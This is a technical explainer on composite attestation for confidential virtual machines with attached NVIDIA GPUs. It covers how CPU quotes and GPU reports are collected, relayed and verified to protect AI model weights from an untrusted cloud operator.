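# Composite attestation of confidential virtual machines and their GPUs

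## What can the CPU and the GPU each prove, and why is neither proof enough?

Composite attestation is a set of methods for remotely checking that a virtual machine and its attached graphics processor (GPU) form one protected system. It is part of confidential computing, which uses hardware features to shield data from a computer's operator while the computer is processing it. The central processor (CPU) and the GPU usually come from different manufacturers. Each chip produces a statement about itself, signed under its own manufacturer's keys, and neither statement covers the other chip. Anyone who wants to send a secret to the pair therefore has to find a way to join the two statements.

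Suppose a company has trained an AI model and wants to run it on rented hardware while protecting the weights, the numbers that training produced. It rents a virtual machine with one GPU from a cloud operator it does not trust. The operator controls the physical server, the host operating system and the hypervisor, which is the program that divides a server into virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the operator can take the weights. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory and registers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) adds that the weights, prompts and generated text all sit unencrypted in host memory and on the links between chips while a model runs.

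The model owner ships the weights encrypted and keeps the key, so the encrypted file can sit on the operator's disk without much harm. The owner then has to decide when to release the key. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe nearly the same arrangement as a use case in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general framework for attestation. In that use case, a protected environment proves its state, and a service then releases the key to a model already stored there in encrypted form.

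Their framework also defines the terms used here. Evidence is the data, normally signed, that hardware reports about its identity, firmware and configuration. A verifier is the software or service that checks evidence against reference values, which are the measurements expected from a genuine, approved component, and issues a result. The relying party, here the model owner, acts on that result and may also run the verifier.

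### What the CPU can prove

A confidential VM ("the guest") runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates so that the operator cannot read or alter its contents through software. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

On AMD's chips, a small separate processor on the CPU die generates an encryption key for each guest, and the memory controller uses that key to encrypt everything the guest writes to memory. The hypervisor sees ciphertext when it reads the guest's memory or saved registers, and the hardware detects attempts to swap, replay or remap the guest's memory pages. TDX provides much the same protection by somewhat different means. The protection ends at the edge of the CPU package. Devices on PCIe, the bus that connects the CPU to the GPU, are untrusted, and according to Asad and colleagues, the hypervisor can control "the I/O devices the guest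 believes it is interacting with."

The CPU's evidence about a guest is the CPU quote (AMD calls it an attestation report). It has four parts that matter here.

On TDX, the launch measurement is a 48-byte hash of the guest's firmware. The hardware computes it while creating the guest, and nobody can change it afterwards. AMD's launch measurement covers more. It includes each page of the guest's initial memory in turn, along with the page's address and type, so changing a single byte or the loading order changes the result. In a typical setup, the measurement covers the firmware, the Linux kernel, the initial ramdisk and the kernel's command line.

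**Runtime measurements.** TDX has four further registers for what the guest loads later. According to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026), software can only extend them, by the rule

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ data),

where ‖ means joining the two strings end to end. Since each value depends on the one before, software cannot remove an entry once it has gone in. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* notes that the rest of the boot chain goes into these registers and that users can add measurements of their own to the last of them. AMD's launch measurement does not extend past launch. If the guest loads its GPU driver from disk after boot, the driver leaves no trace in that measurement, unless the measured part of the image checks the driver first.

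The **report data** is a 64-byte field that the guest can fill with any data, and the signature covers it. For example, the guest can generate a new key pair for an encrypted connection and put a hash of the public key in the field. A model owner who receives the quote and the public key can then tell that the connection ends inside the attested guest and not in a program run by the operator. The guest can tie other data to the quote in the same way, using a hash for anything longer than 64 bytes.

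**Signature.** On TDX, the CPU first produces a local report with a keyed checksum. *PAL\*M* (2026) describes how an Intel program called the quoting enclave then validates the checksum, because the report has passed through the untrusted hypervisor, and turns the report into a signed quote. The quoting enclave runs in SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs. Its signature can be traced to certificates that Intel issues, through what *Proof of Cloud* (2025) calls a "hardware-rooted, verifiable trust chain". AMD's on-die security processor signs directly, with a key that it derives from secrets in the chip's fuses and from the current firmware versions.

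A valid signature proves only that the quote came from genuine hardware. The verifier still has to compare the measurements with reference values, confirm that debugging is off and reject firmware with known vulnerabilities. Producing the reference values takes work because whoever builds the guest image must compute the expected measurement in advance, which requires a build that is reproducible byte for byte. Even one stray timestamp in a binary changes the measurement. A match identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs or that nobody has compromised it since launch.

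The operator could also record a good quote, tamper with the machine, and present the old quote later. To prevent this, the model owner sends a nonce, an unpredictable single-use value, and the guest puts it in the report data, alone or hashed together with a key. When the nonce comes back under the CPU's signature, the model owner knows that the CPU signed the quote after the nonce was created. It still doesn't know when the measurements were taken, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that they may be much older than the signature.

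### What the GPU can prove

Disks and network cards pose little risk to a confidential VM's data because the guest can encrypt the data before sending it to them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that this doesn't work for a GPU, which needs the weights in plaintext in its own memory to compute on them. The GPU therefore needs its own protection.

NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the guest. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the mode for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how data moves in this mode. The NVIDIA driver inside the guest and the firmware on the GPU first establish a shared secret key using SPDM, a standard protocol for device security. The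 driver then encrypts the weights and places them in memory that the host can see. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it internally. Each message carries an authentication tag that reveals any alteration, and both ends keep a counter to detect replays.

Confidential mode also disables the hardware debugging port, turns off performance counters that might leak information about the workload, and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic health data. The GPU can then sign a report on its firmware and configuration, using a key that traces back to an identity NVIDIA burns into each chip.

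The GPU's protections are worth little without a CPU TEE. The driver's end of the encrypted channel is in the virtual machine's memory, and so are the weights just before the driver encrypts them. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor could read both without attacking the GPU. Gu and colleagues add that the guest has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises the guest has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too. NVIDIA therefore requires a CPU with TDX or AMD's SEV, and recommends SEV-SNP because it defends against memory tampering. Intel (2026) writes in the documentation for its Trust Authority attestation service that a GPU "on its own is not a complete TEE" and treats GPU-only attestation as the weaker option.

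### Two valid proofs and a stolen model

Suppose the model owner checks only the CPU quote, which shows a genuine guest, matching measurements and a fresh nonce, but the operator has left the GPU's confidential mode off. The operator can do this because the two protections are turned on separately. In Asad and Grunseid's benchmarks, "CC on" meant setting a bit on each GPU through a hardware register and launching the virtual machine as a TDX guest. They always changed both together to keep the comparison clean, but a hostile operator can turn on only the CPU's protection. Neither Intel's measurements nor AMD's report includes a field for the mode of an attached GPU, so the quote looks the same either way. The model owner releases the key, the guest decrypts the weights, and the driver copies them in plaintext through shared memory and across PCIe to a GPU that the host can inspect.

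Software in the guest could check the GPU's mode first and refuse to continue. That would help only if the check is part of the measured image and the model owner knows that it is.

Now suppose the model owner also asks for a GPU report. The operator has one server running the model owner's guest with an unprotected GPU, and another with a genuine H100 in confidential mode, running another customer's work. The operator forwards the model owner's nonce to the second server and returns the report from its H100. NVIDIA's signature is valid, the firmware matches the reference values and the nonce is correct, but that GPU will never receive the model owner's weights. The nonce shows that the report is recent, but not which machine the GPU is in.

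This evidence relay is an example of a more general danger that Birkholz and colleagues describe, in which a verifier may accept statements from a different, more trustworthy environment than the one in question. Packaging the two reports together doesn't rule this out. Intel's client software collects the CPU and GPU evidence independently, and Intel's documentation allows for a GPU that is "local or remote".

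The model owner therefore has to learn three things before it releases the key:

1. The VM is genuine. It runs in a real CPU TEE with acceptable firmware, from the image the model owner expects.
2. The GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, with approved firmware.
3. This VM is using this GPU. The encrypted channel that will carry the weights ends in the GPU that signed the report.

The CPU quote can establish facts about the VM and the GPU report can establish facts about the GPU, but their separate signatures don't guarantee that the two are paired. Birkholz and colleagues model systems like this as a "composite device". Their example is a large router in which a main slot collects evidence from all the other slots, adds evidence about how the whole router fits together, and sends everything to the verifier. In a confidential VM, the guest is the natural candidate for the main slot's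 role. Its evidence about which GPU it is communicating with is only as trustworthy as the software that produces it, so the model owner has another reason to care about the guest's measurements.

### Which attackers count

All three vendors design against hostile host software. AMD's threat model assumes a malicious hypervisor. For the GPU, Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who can watch and alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU, load different firmware onto the card, move GPUs from one confidential VM to another, or remove a card from the server. The swaps and misconfigurations above are therefore within scope, but denial of service is not, because the operator can always switch the machine off.

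NVIDIA and the CPU vendors differ on which physical attacks they cover. Nertney and Mandakolathur count "basic physical attacks" as in scope for NVIDIA, and set the goal that interposers, devices inserted into a connection to eavesdrop on it, cannot leak data from PCIe or from the server's DDR memory. The GPU's encryption protects data on PCIe, but DDR memory is the CPU vendor's responsibility, and the CPU vendors exclude this kind of attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Overview* promises protection only against "offline" physical attacks, such as reading memory chips after a shutdown. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers used an interposer on DDR5 memory to compromise encrypted data in a running system. AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because such attacks were out of scope, and Intel took the same position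 in *TEE.fail* (2025). The weights pass through CPU memory on their way to the GPU, so the model owner can rely only on the CPU vendors' narrower promise.

Physical attacks can also compromise the evidence. Intel (2025) acknowledges that two earlier interposer attacks could target SGX attestation keys. An SGX enclave signs TDX quotes, so in principle an attacker who stole its key could sign convincing quotes for virtual machines that run outside any TEE.

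Vendors undertake to repair their defences against in-scope attacks, though those defences can still fail. In April 2026 AMD published guidance on Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious host read a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD gave the flaw a vulnerability number and, as Tom's Hardware reported, issued patches for three generations of its processors. A verifier can benefit from such a repair by requiring a minimum firmware version, but it has no comparable setting for an interposer.

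The company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. Asad and colleagues note that this company is untrusted under the threat model as the hypervisor's operator but trusted as the building's owner. The model owner can assume that the operator will lie about which GPU is attached, but has to rely on it not to open the server and wire a probe to the memory. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and suggests that platform owners use their certificates during attestation to show which machines they control.

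## How does the confidential VM collect evidence from its GPU?

A program inside the guest requests a signed report from the GPU and forwards it to whoever will check it, so the model owner never communicates with the GPU directly. The details below come from NVIDIA's hardware, mainly the H100, the first GPU with a confidential mode.

### From the nonce to the signed report

*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft, describes a setup process that begins before the guest boots. The operator's host writes the confidential-mode setting to a memory chip on the card and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware then wipes the GPU's memory, sets up a firewall against the host and only then enables the PCIe connection. When the guest boots and loads the NVIDIA driver, the driver and the GPU set up their encrypted session.

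From then on, guest software can request a report whenever it likes. In the running example, collection goes as follows:

1. The model owner sends a nonce to a collector program in the guest. The workflow that Nertney (2023) describes in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper, calls for at least 128 random bits.
2. The collector gives the nonce to NVML, NVIDIA's management library, which passes the request to the GPU driver in the guest's kernel.
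3. The driver sends the request on to the GPU.
4. The GPU puts its measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it with its attestation key.
5. The driver returns the report, together with the certificates that a verifier needs to check the signature.
6. The collector sends the report and certificates to the verifier, which may be another program in the guest or a service elsewhere.

As with the CPU quote, the signed nonce rules out an old report, and guest software cannot edit the report without invalidating the signature.

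It isn't entirely clear which part of the GPU does the signing. NVIDIA's patents describe a security processor called SEC2 doing it, while an NVIDIA talk identified a different one, the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues, who pieced the design together from patents, talks and experiments, suspect that NVIDIA moved the function from one to the other as the design evolved. Both processors are inside the GPU's trusted boundary, so the model owner doesn't need to know which one signs.

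### The tools a guest uses today

NVIDIA's current software for collecting GPU evidence consists of its Attestation SDK, an open-source C++ library, and `nvattest`, a command-line program built on it. NVIDIA released version 1.0.0 in January 2026. For confidential computing, the SDK needs a confidential VM running Ubuntu 22.04 or 24.04 with NVML installed.

NVIDIA has replaced the Python tools from its nvTrust project, though much of the older writing on GPU attestation describes them. According to NVIDIA's migration guide, the company deprecated the Python SDK on March 15, 2026 and ended support, including security patches, on September 15. The `nvattest` command replaces the old `cc_admin` command.

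The new program's `nvattest attest` subcommand collects the evidence and checks it. `nvattest collect-evidence` only collects it, which suits a model owner who wants someone outside the guest to check it. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* shows that both accept a nonce through the `--nonce` option. With JSON output, `collect-evidence` produces one entry per GPU, containing the GPU's architecture, the nonce, the evidence and the certificates.

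A verifier can check that file later, but whoever runs the check has to supply the matching nonce separately. The model owner should use its own record of the nonce it sent, not the copy in the file, because software in the guest wrote the file.

### Five certificates and a derived key

A signature is useful only if the verifier can trace the signing key back to NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues intercepted the exchange on an H100 and found a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver.

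| Certificate | Comes from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key that checks the report's signature |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this particular chip |
| Provisioner | Driver | Vouches for the device identity certificate |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner certificate to the root |
| Root | Driver | NVIDIA's self-signed starting point for trust |

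A malicious driver could supply forged certificates. A forged provisioner or model certificate does no harm, because it would not trace back to NVIDIA's real root. But there is no higher certificate to check the root against, so a malicious driver could invent a root, issue a chain of fake certificates beneath it and present a report from a GPU that doesn't exist. NVIDIA's verifier therefore discards the driver's root and uses its own stored copy. A model owner who does the checking should do the same, with a copy obtained independently of the cloud operator.

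The GPU has an attestation key, which signs its reports, and a permanent device identity key, which signs the attestation key's certificate. NVIDIA burns the private half of the identity key into the chip's fuses during manufacturing and, Nertney writes, destroys all other copies.

The GPU creates the attestation key while it starts up. Gu and colleagues describe the process. Code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture, runs first. The GPU then loads and authenticates the first piece of replaceable firmware. It combines a secret held in its fuses with measurements of specific firmware, and derives the attestation key pair from the result:

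attestation key pair = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements).

Finally, it signs the new public key with the device identity key, which produces the attestation certificate.

The GPU signs with an attestation key that depends on both its fused secret and its measured firmware. Another chip can't produce the same key because its fused secret is different, and the key changes on the same chip if any of the measured firmware changes.

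The derivation is also deterministic. Nertney notes that the GPU repeats it at each full chip reset, and with the same secret and firmware it should produce the same key. The attestation key therefore can't show when the GPU last started or which guest has used it since, and only the nonce shows that a report is recent.

### What the report covers and what it leaves out

The report has two parts. One is a set of 64 measurement records, each with a hash of some component or setting. The other is a block of plain data that identifies the driver and firmware versions, which a verifier uses to look up the right reference values. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud group the contents roughly like this:

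| What the GPU reports on | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fuses | Whether debugging is possible, which firmware NVIDIA has revoked, confidential-computing features |
| VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card | Signatures of the firmware it loads, tables for initializing the device |
| Firmware that the driver loads | Signatures of the code for the security processors |
| Start-up configuration | The PCIe firewall, the state of debugging interfaces |
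| Running configuration | Production or development policy, isolation between TEEs |
| Version and device data | Driver and VBIOS versions, device type, size of protected memory, an event log |

Some of these measurements stay fixed for the whole session. Others can change after start-up, so a report is a snapshot, and a model owner with a long-running job may want to request another one later. The GPU measures only a selection of registers that NVIDIA chose because they matter for security. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would give values that nobody could predict.

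The most important omission from the attestation report is the driver's code. The GPU measures the firmware it receives from the driver but not the driver itself, according to *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (April 2025), the security firm CENSUS's study of an early-access Google Cloud machine that combined Intel TDX with an H100. The attestation report includes the driver's version number, but a modified driver can keep the same number.

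The driver can't use this gap to run its own firmware on the GPU. It places the firmware images in unprotected memory, but the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on them before running them. However, the driver also sets up the encrypted session and encrypts the weights inside the guest, and CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with either step. For instance, it could copy the session keys into memory that the operator can read, and the GPU would still produce valid reports.

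Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU. CENSUS suggests Linux features such as dm-verity, which checks data against known hashes as the system reads it from disk. If the measured part of the guest image enforces such a check, the CPU quote indirectly covers the driver.

The report also doesn't identify the confidential VM that requested it, and it doesn't measure the programs or model weights that the VM later sends to the GPU.

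### The ready state

A GPU in confidential mode cannot run programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU computing, until software in the guest switches it into a "ready" state. The command for this is `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`. In its setup guide, Google Cloud tells users to run it after every reboot.

The GPU's ready state is a switch and doesn't show that the GPU has passed a test. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, part of the documentation for its management library, gives the state two values, one for accepting client requests and one for not accepting them. The intended order is to attest the GPU first and set the state to ready only if the result is good, but the hardware doesn't enforce this. In Google Cloud's guide, the user confirms that the driver reports confidential mode as on, then runs the command that makes the GPU ready, with no attestation in between.

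The old Python SDK turned the switch on automatically after attestation. The current SDK does not change it, and NVIDIA tells users to turn it on themselves, or have their management software do so, before giving the GPU any work. This lets the guest's developers apply their own policy first. However, a team that moves to `nvattest` and finds that its GPU won't run jobs could easily make the mistake of adding the switch-on command to a start-up script, where it would run whether or not attestation had succeeded.

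The model owner couldn't detect this from the GPU's evidence. CENSUS found that the GPU report does not reflect the ready state and that the state has no technical definition. The firm still considered the ready state a useful safeguard because it blocks work until somebody has set up the environment properly. In the firm's test setup, though, the guest confirmed that the GPU was already in the ready state before attesting it.

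The model owner can know that a failed check would have kept the GPU switched off only if they know what the guest's start-up code does. That code needs to be in the measured image so that the CPU quote covers it.

### Does the GPU withhold its session keys until attestation succeeds?

Asad and Grunseid describe a stronger safeguard in the background section of their Blackwell benchmarking paper, where they write that the GPU releases "its CC session keys only after the attestation chain validates." If this were true, the model owner could treat a working encrypted channel as a sign that attestation had succeeded, because a guest that skipped the check would have no keys and couldn't send the weights.

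NVIDIA's documentation gives a different order, which is better supported. According to Nertney, the session starts when the driver loads. The driver and the GPU perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public value and both then calculate the same secret. The GPU therefore doesn't hold a finished key that it could release after passing verification. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud also say that the driver establishes the session first. The tenant's software then gathers the report, someone verifies it, and only then are CUDA programs allowed to run.

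Independent work on the H100 supports this account. Gu and colleagues added monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver and found that the driver and the GPU negotiate a master secret during initialization. The driver and the GPU derive all 44 session keys from this secret, covering commands, memory transfers and the other channels. Verification comes afterwards, and when it ends the user "can choose" to make the GPU ready.

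Asad and Grunseid used newer Blackwell GPUs (B200), but their paper offers no evidence that Blackwell works differently. They tested the system's speed and didn't measure attestation or audit any security property. The sentence only describes that system in passing. NVIDIA's current SDK documentation still describes a manual switch after attestation and doesn't mention the GPU releasing keys.

Software in the guest controls whether the GPU accepts work. A guest can have an encrypted connection to a GPU that nobody has attested. The model owner should therefore release its decryption key only after attestation, and it has to enforce that condition itself.

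### Why the guest asks the questions

The model owner can't query the GPU directly, because the GPU has no network connection of its own and software reaches its attestation function through the driver, which runs in the guest. The host has a physical path to the card, but confidential mode blocks most access through it. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register space from the host. With confidential mode on, 0.02% of the reads returned a nonzero value, compared with 7.94% when it was off.

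The guest also has its own reason to request evidence from the GPU, since it is about to send the weights there and is the other endpoint of the encrypted session. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) even describes the party that challenges the GPU as a relying party inside the confidential VM. In this system, a kernel module measured at boot requests GPU attestation from the driver. The system then sends the evidence for both the VM and the GPUs to a separate service, which provides decryption keys only after approving the evidence.

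A remote model owner therefore receives the GPU's evidence through the guest. How much it has to trust the guest depends partly on who chooses the nonce. In the CENSUS setup, the remote client chose the nonce for the CPU quote, but a server inside the guest generated a new one for the GPU, so the client had to trust that server to use a fresh value. A model owner that also supplies the GPU's nonce can check for itself that the report is recent.

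Even then, the guest must be trusted to request the report from the right GPU. A dishonest collector in the guest could help relay a report from a different GPU, or ignore a bad result and switch the GPU to ready anyway. The GPU's signature doesn't prevent either, because the report would be genuine in both cases.

The model owner's defence is to establish which software is requesting the GPU's evidence. CENSUS's client did this by checking the CPU quote first. The quote contained a hash of the guest server's certificate, so the client could then request the GPU evidence over a connection it knew ended in the attested guest. This works only if the quote covers the collector, NVML and the kernel driver, either directly or through a measured component that checks them.

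Whether the GPU evidence can be trusted also depends on who controls the guest after launch. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, the widely used system for managing cloud software, can normally open a command line inside a confidential VM and act with full privileges. Such an administrator could replace the collector after the CPU had measured the original, and the launch measurement would still match. The model owner therefore needs an image that rules out this kind of access.

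## Should the GPU evidence be checked inside the VM or by a remote service?

Once the guest has a signed GPU report and its certificates, someone has to check them. NVIDIA publishes a verifier that customers can run themselves, including inside the guest, and also operates a remote service that performs the same check. Intel and others offer services that check CPU and GPU evidence together. In every case, the model owner is far from the machine, so it needs a result it has reason to believe.

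### What a GPU verifier checks

The checks are much the same whoever performs them. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* gives a single list of results for both its own software and its remote service. A verifier goes through them in roughly this order:

1. It follows the certificates from the GPU's attestation key up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root. It also compares a firmware identifier in the attestation certificate with the one in the report, since the GPU derives that key from its firmware.
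2. It asks NVIDIA whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It does this through OCSP, the Online Certificate Status Protocol, and the answer is "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
3. It checks the signature on the report.
4. It compares the nonce in the report with the one that the requester chose.
5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions, fetches the reference values (RIMs) for each, and compares them with the measurements in the report.

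The second step matters more for GPUs than for most things that have certificates. Intel publishes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs in which the attestation certificates expire on December 31, 9999. If somebody extracted the key from such a chip, NVIDIA would have to revoke the certificate rather than wait for it to expire. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users who find a revoked certificate in the GPU's chain to stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

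In the fifth step, the verifier must check NVIDIA's signature on each RIM, the certificates behind that signature and their revocation status. It also confirms that each RIM is for the right version and that the two RIMs don't both define a value for the same measurement record. Anyone can query NVIDIA's RIM service. An IETF wiki page gives an example of the service's RIM names, `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`, which is for one driver version on the H100's chip.

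Because the verifier looks up the RIM by version, a match shows that the GPU's firmware is what NVIDIA published for that version. An old version with a known flaw can still match its own RIM, unless NVIDIA has revoked the RIM's certificate. The result includes both version numbers, so the model owner can set a minimum for each.

A measurement mismatch doesn't always indicate an attack. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA's diagnostics permanently disable faulty memory channels by programming fuses, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognise this change, so a healthy GPU with one of those drivers can fail attestation.

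### A verifier inside the guest

The guest can check the report itself, using a program that collects it, works through the five steps and returns the result to the calling software. Only the comparison is local. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* lists the company's RIM and OCSP services as components of this arrangement, so the guest normally needs a connection to both. On a machine with no internet access, the check fails when the revocation request times out.

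The guest can use the result to refuse to send the weights to a GPU that fails. The result is much less useful to the model owner because no independent party signs it. The owner receives a message from the guest that the GPU passed, but a program that never contacted a GPU could send the same message.

The CPU quote can make that message believable. If the quote shows that the guest booted an image containing a known verifier, and the image's start-up code halts if the check fails, the owner can infer that a guest that asks for the key must have passed. NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification* similarly recommends using the local verifier only inside a TEE connected to the GPU, or in a remote attestation service running in a secure cloud environment, because elsewhere an attacker with high privileges on the host could compromise the check.

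The quote has to cover the verifier's configuration as well as its code. *Release/v2.3.0 (#96)*, an update to NVIDIA's older Python tools, let guest software choose the addresses of the RIM and OCSP services and turn off the nonce in revocation requests. The current toolkit can take the OCSP address from an environment variable, according to NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*. An attacker who changes an address can't forge a RIM or a revocation response, since NVIDIA signs both. But with the nonce off, the attacker could replay an old "good" response for a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked. Each response has an expiry time, which limits this attack as long as the verifier's clock is right, but a guest may get its clock time from the host.

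The verifier's stored copy of NVIDIA's root certificate matters even more, because anyone who replaces it can forge RIMs and revocation answers as well as GPU reports. The measured image must therefore fix the verifier's code, settings and root certificate.

The owner can't trust a local pass without the CPU quote. The guest could sign its result, but the owner would still need a quote to establish that only an approved guest holds the signing key. The owner can avoid this problem by taking the raw report from the guest and running NVIDIA's verifier on its own machine. It then doesn't rely on the guest to check the report, but it still relies on the guest to have requested the report from the right GPU.

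### NVIDIA's remote service

NVIDIA has offered its Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) since July 2023. Usually, software in the guest sends NRAS the report, the certificates and the nonce. NRAS checks them and returns a signed token in the standard Entity Attestation Token format, which anyone with NVIDIA's public keys can check. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service describes NRAS as running in an attested enclave in the cloud. It also discloses that NVIDIA collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, which a model owner or cloud operator may not want to share.

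A model owner who relies on the token must trust NVIDIA to run NRAS properly and protect the key that signs the tokens. The owner already trusts NVIDIA to build the GPU, certify its identity and publish the reference values, so using NRAS adds something else NVIDIA could get wrong but doesn't require trusting another company.

NVIDIA claims "the highest level of security" for attestation through its remote service, NRAS, in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. Its *Integration Options* likewise rates remote attestation "Highest" and local verification "High".

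That ranking makes sense for the checking step. A guest with a doctored verifier can report a false pass, but it can't forge NVIDIA's signature on a token. The weakness is in the collection step, which NVIDIA's list of components assigns to guest-side software. NRAS can't determine which server a GPU is in, so it would issue a valid token for a report that the operator had relayed from another customer's H100.

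The model owner also needs to receive the token itself, check NVIDIA's signature on it and compare the nonce inside with the one the owner sent. In NVIDIA's sample code, software in the guest calls NRAS and gets the result back. If that software only reports to the owner that the GPU passed, the owner is still trusting the guest, as with a local verifier. The nonce comparison is easy to miss because the older Python toolkit generates a nonce if the caller doesn't provide one.

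The caller also has some influence over the checks. NVIDIA puts the certificates for pre-release drivers' RIMs "on hold", a kind of revocation. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, NRAS accepted such drivers by default until December 2024. It now accepts them only if the caller sends a special header, but the caller is often the guest. The claims include a warning field for certificates on hold, so an owner who doesn't want pre-release drivers should check that field as well as the overall result.

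An unsigned pass from a guest whose CPU quote covers the driver, the collector and the verifier is stronger evidence for the model owner than a signed token from a guest whose CPU quote nobody has checked. With the unsigned pass, approved software chose which GPU to request a report from and also checked the report. In either case, the owner needs the CPU quote to know where the GPU report came from. An NRAS token without a CPU quote is therefore a weak basis for releasing the weights, although "most secure" is a fair description of NRAS as a place to check a report.

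Even when the owner has a good quote, using NRAS simplifies the guest image, which no longer needs the code that parses RIMs, the stored root certificate or the settings for the look-ups. This leaves fewer places for mistakes. An attacker who takes over the guest after launch also can't forge a token, though they could still send NRAS a report from another GPU.

### A third party that checks both chips

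The model owner has to check a CPU quote anyway, so it may prefer to send both the CPU and GPU evidence to one service, such as Intel Trust Authority. This service checks the TDX quote itself and by default forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. When NRAS returns NVIDIA's token, Intel verifies the token's certificate and puts the token's claims into a new token that Intel signs.

The owner then trusts two verifiers, NVIDIA to judge the GPU and Intel to judge the CPU and pass on NVIDIA's findings accurately. An owner using TDX already trusts Intel as the maker of the CPU. The GPU evidence still comes from client software on the machine, so Intel can't determine where the GPU is any better than NRAS can.

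Intel can also check the GPU evidence with a verifier that it runs alongside its own service, instead of calling NRAS. The owner then relies on Intel to carry out the GPU checks correctly, though Intel still gets the RIMs and revocation status from NVIDIA. According to Intel's June 2026 documentation, error handling in this mode is unfinished.

An owner who doesn't want to rely on someone else's service can run Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker. NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide recommends running it in a separate trusted environment for production and notes that it needs neither a GPU nor confidential-computing hardware. By default, Trustee still sends GPU evidence to NRAS. In Red Hat's build, described in *Chapter 1. Discover*, Trustee acts as a proxy so that guests can get their GPUs attested without direct internet access.

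Red Hat also describes a local mode, in which the owner enters the expected GPU measurements by hand and Trustee contacts no NVIDIA service. This removes the network dependence, but Trustee then can't check with NVIDIA for revoked certificates. Version 1.12 of Red Hat's OpenShift sandboxed containers doesn't support local mode, and Red Hat classes all GPU attestation as a preview feature that it doesn't recommend for production.

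Fortanix sells another combination of verifier and key manager. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a setup in which the guest gets the model's keys only after Fortanix has checked both the CPU and GPU evidence. Customers can use Fortanix's hosted service or run the software on their own premises.

### When NVIDIA's services are out of reach

*Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a feature request to NVIDIA, objects that every pod, the unit in which Kubernetes starts containers, must call NRAS and wait for a reply before it can start. At scale, it argues, this slows start-up and makes the whole system depend on NRAS being available. The request also describes the local verifier as awkward, because the operator must manage revocation data, RIMs and certificates without documented advice on how long to cache them.

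This is one user's account, from someone who describes themselves as fairly new to GPUs and whose test machines have no CPU TEE. But Intel's documentation confirms the dependence on NRAS. If NRAS is slow or unavailable, Intel Trust Authority returns an error and issues no token, even if the CPU quote is valid. Intel recommends that client software retry. If the delay is long enough for the verifier's nonce to expire, the client may have to get a new one and collect the evidence again.

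NVIDIA announced that NRAS and the RIM and OCSP services would require API keys from August 15, 2025, and that it would rate-limit requests without one. Switching to a local verifier doesn't avoid these restrictions. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* for the OCSP service also requires companies to have a commercial licence before they offer the software as part of a paid service.

Running the checks locally removes NRAS as a point of failure. NVIDIA's status page lists NRAS, the RIM service and the OCSP service separately, so a local verifier may keep working while NRAS is down. If either of the other two is down, the verifier needs a cached copy of that service's data.

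RIMs are easy to store in advance because each one belongs to a particular firmware or driver version. Revocation answers go stale much faster. The sample answer in NVIDIA's OCSP documentation is valid for 24 hours. NVIDIA's toolkit can cache each answer for a period the user chooses or until the answer's next scheduled update, whichever comes first. If the sample is typical, a site that loses its connection can keep attesting GPUs for at most a day before its revocation data expires. A cached answer can't contain a nonce the verifier has just generated, so a verifier that uses the cache has to rely on the expiry time instead.

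The feature request also raises the question of who should control such a cache. The cloud operator could run it without being able to forge anything, provided the verifier checks NVIDIA's signatures and the expiry times. At worst, the operator could withhold data or keep serving an old answer until it expires. If answers are valid for 24 hours and the clock is correct, the operator could hide a new revocation for up to a day.

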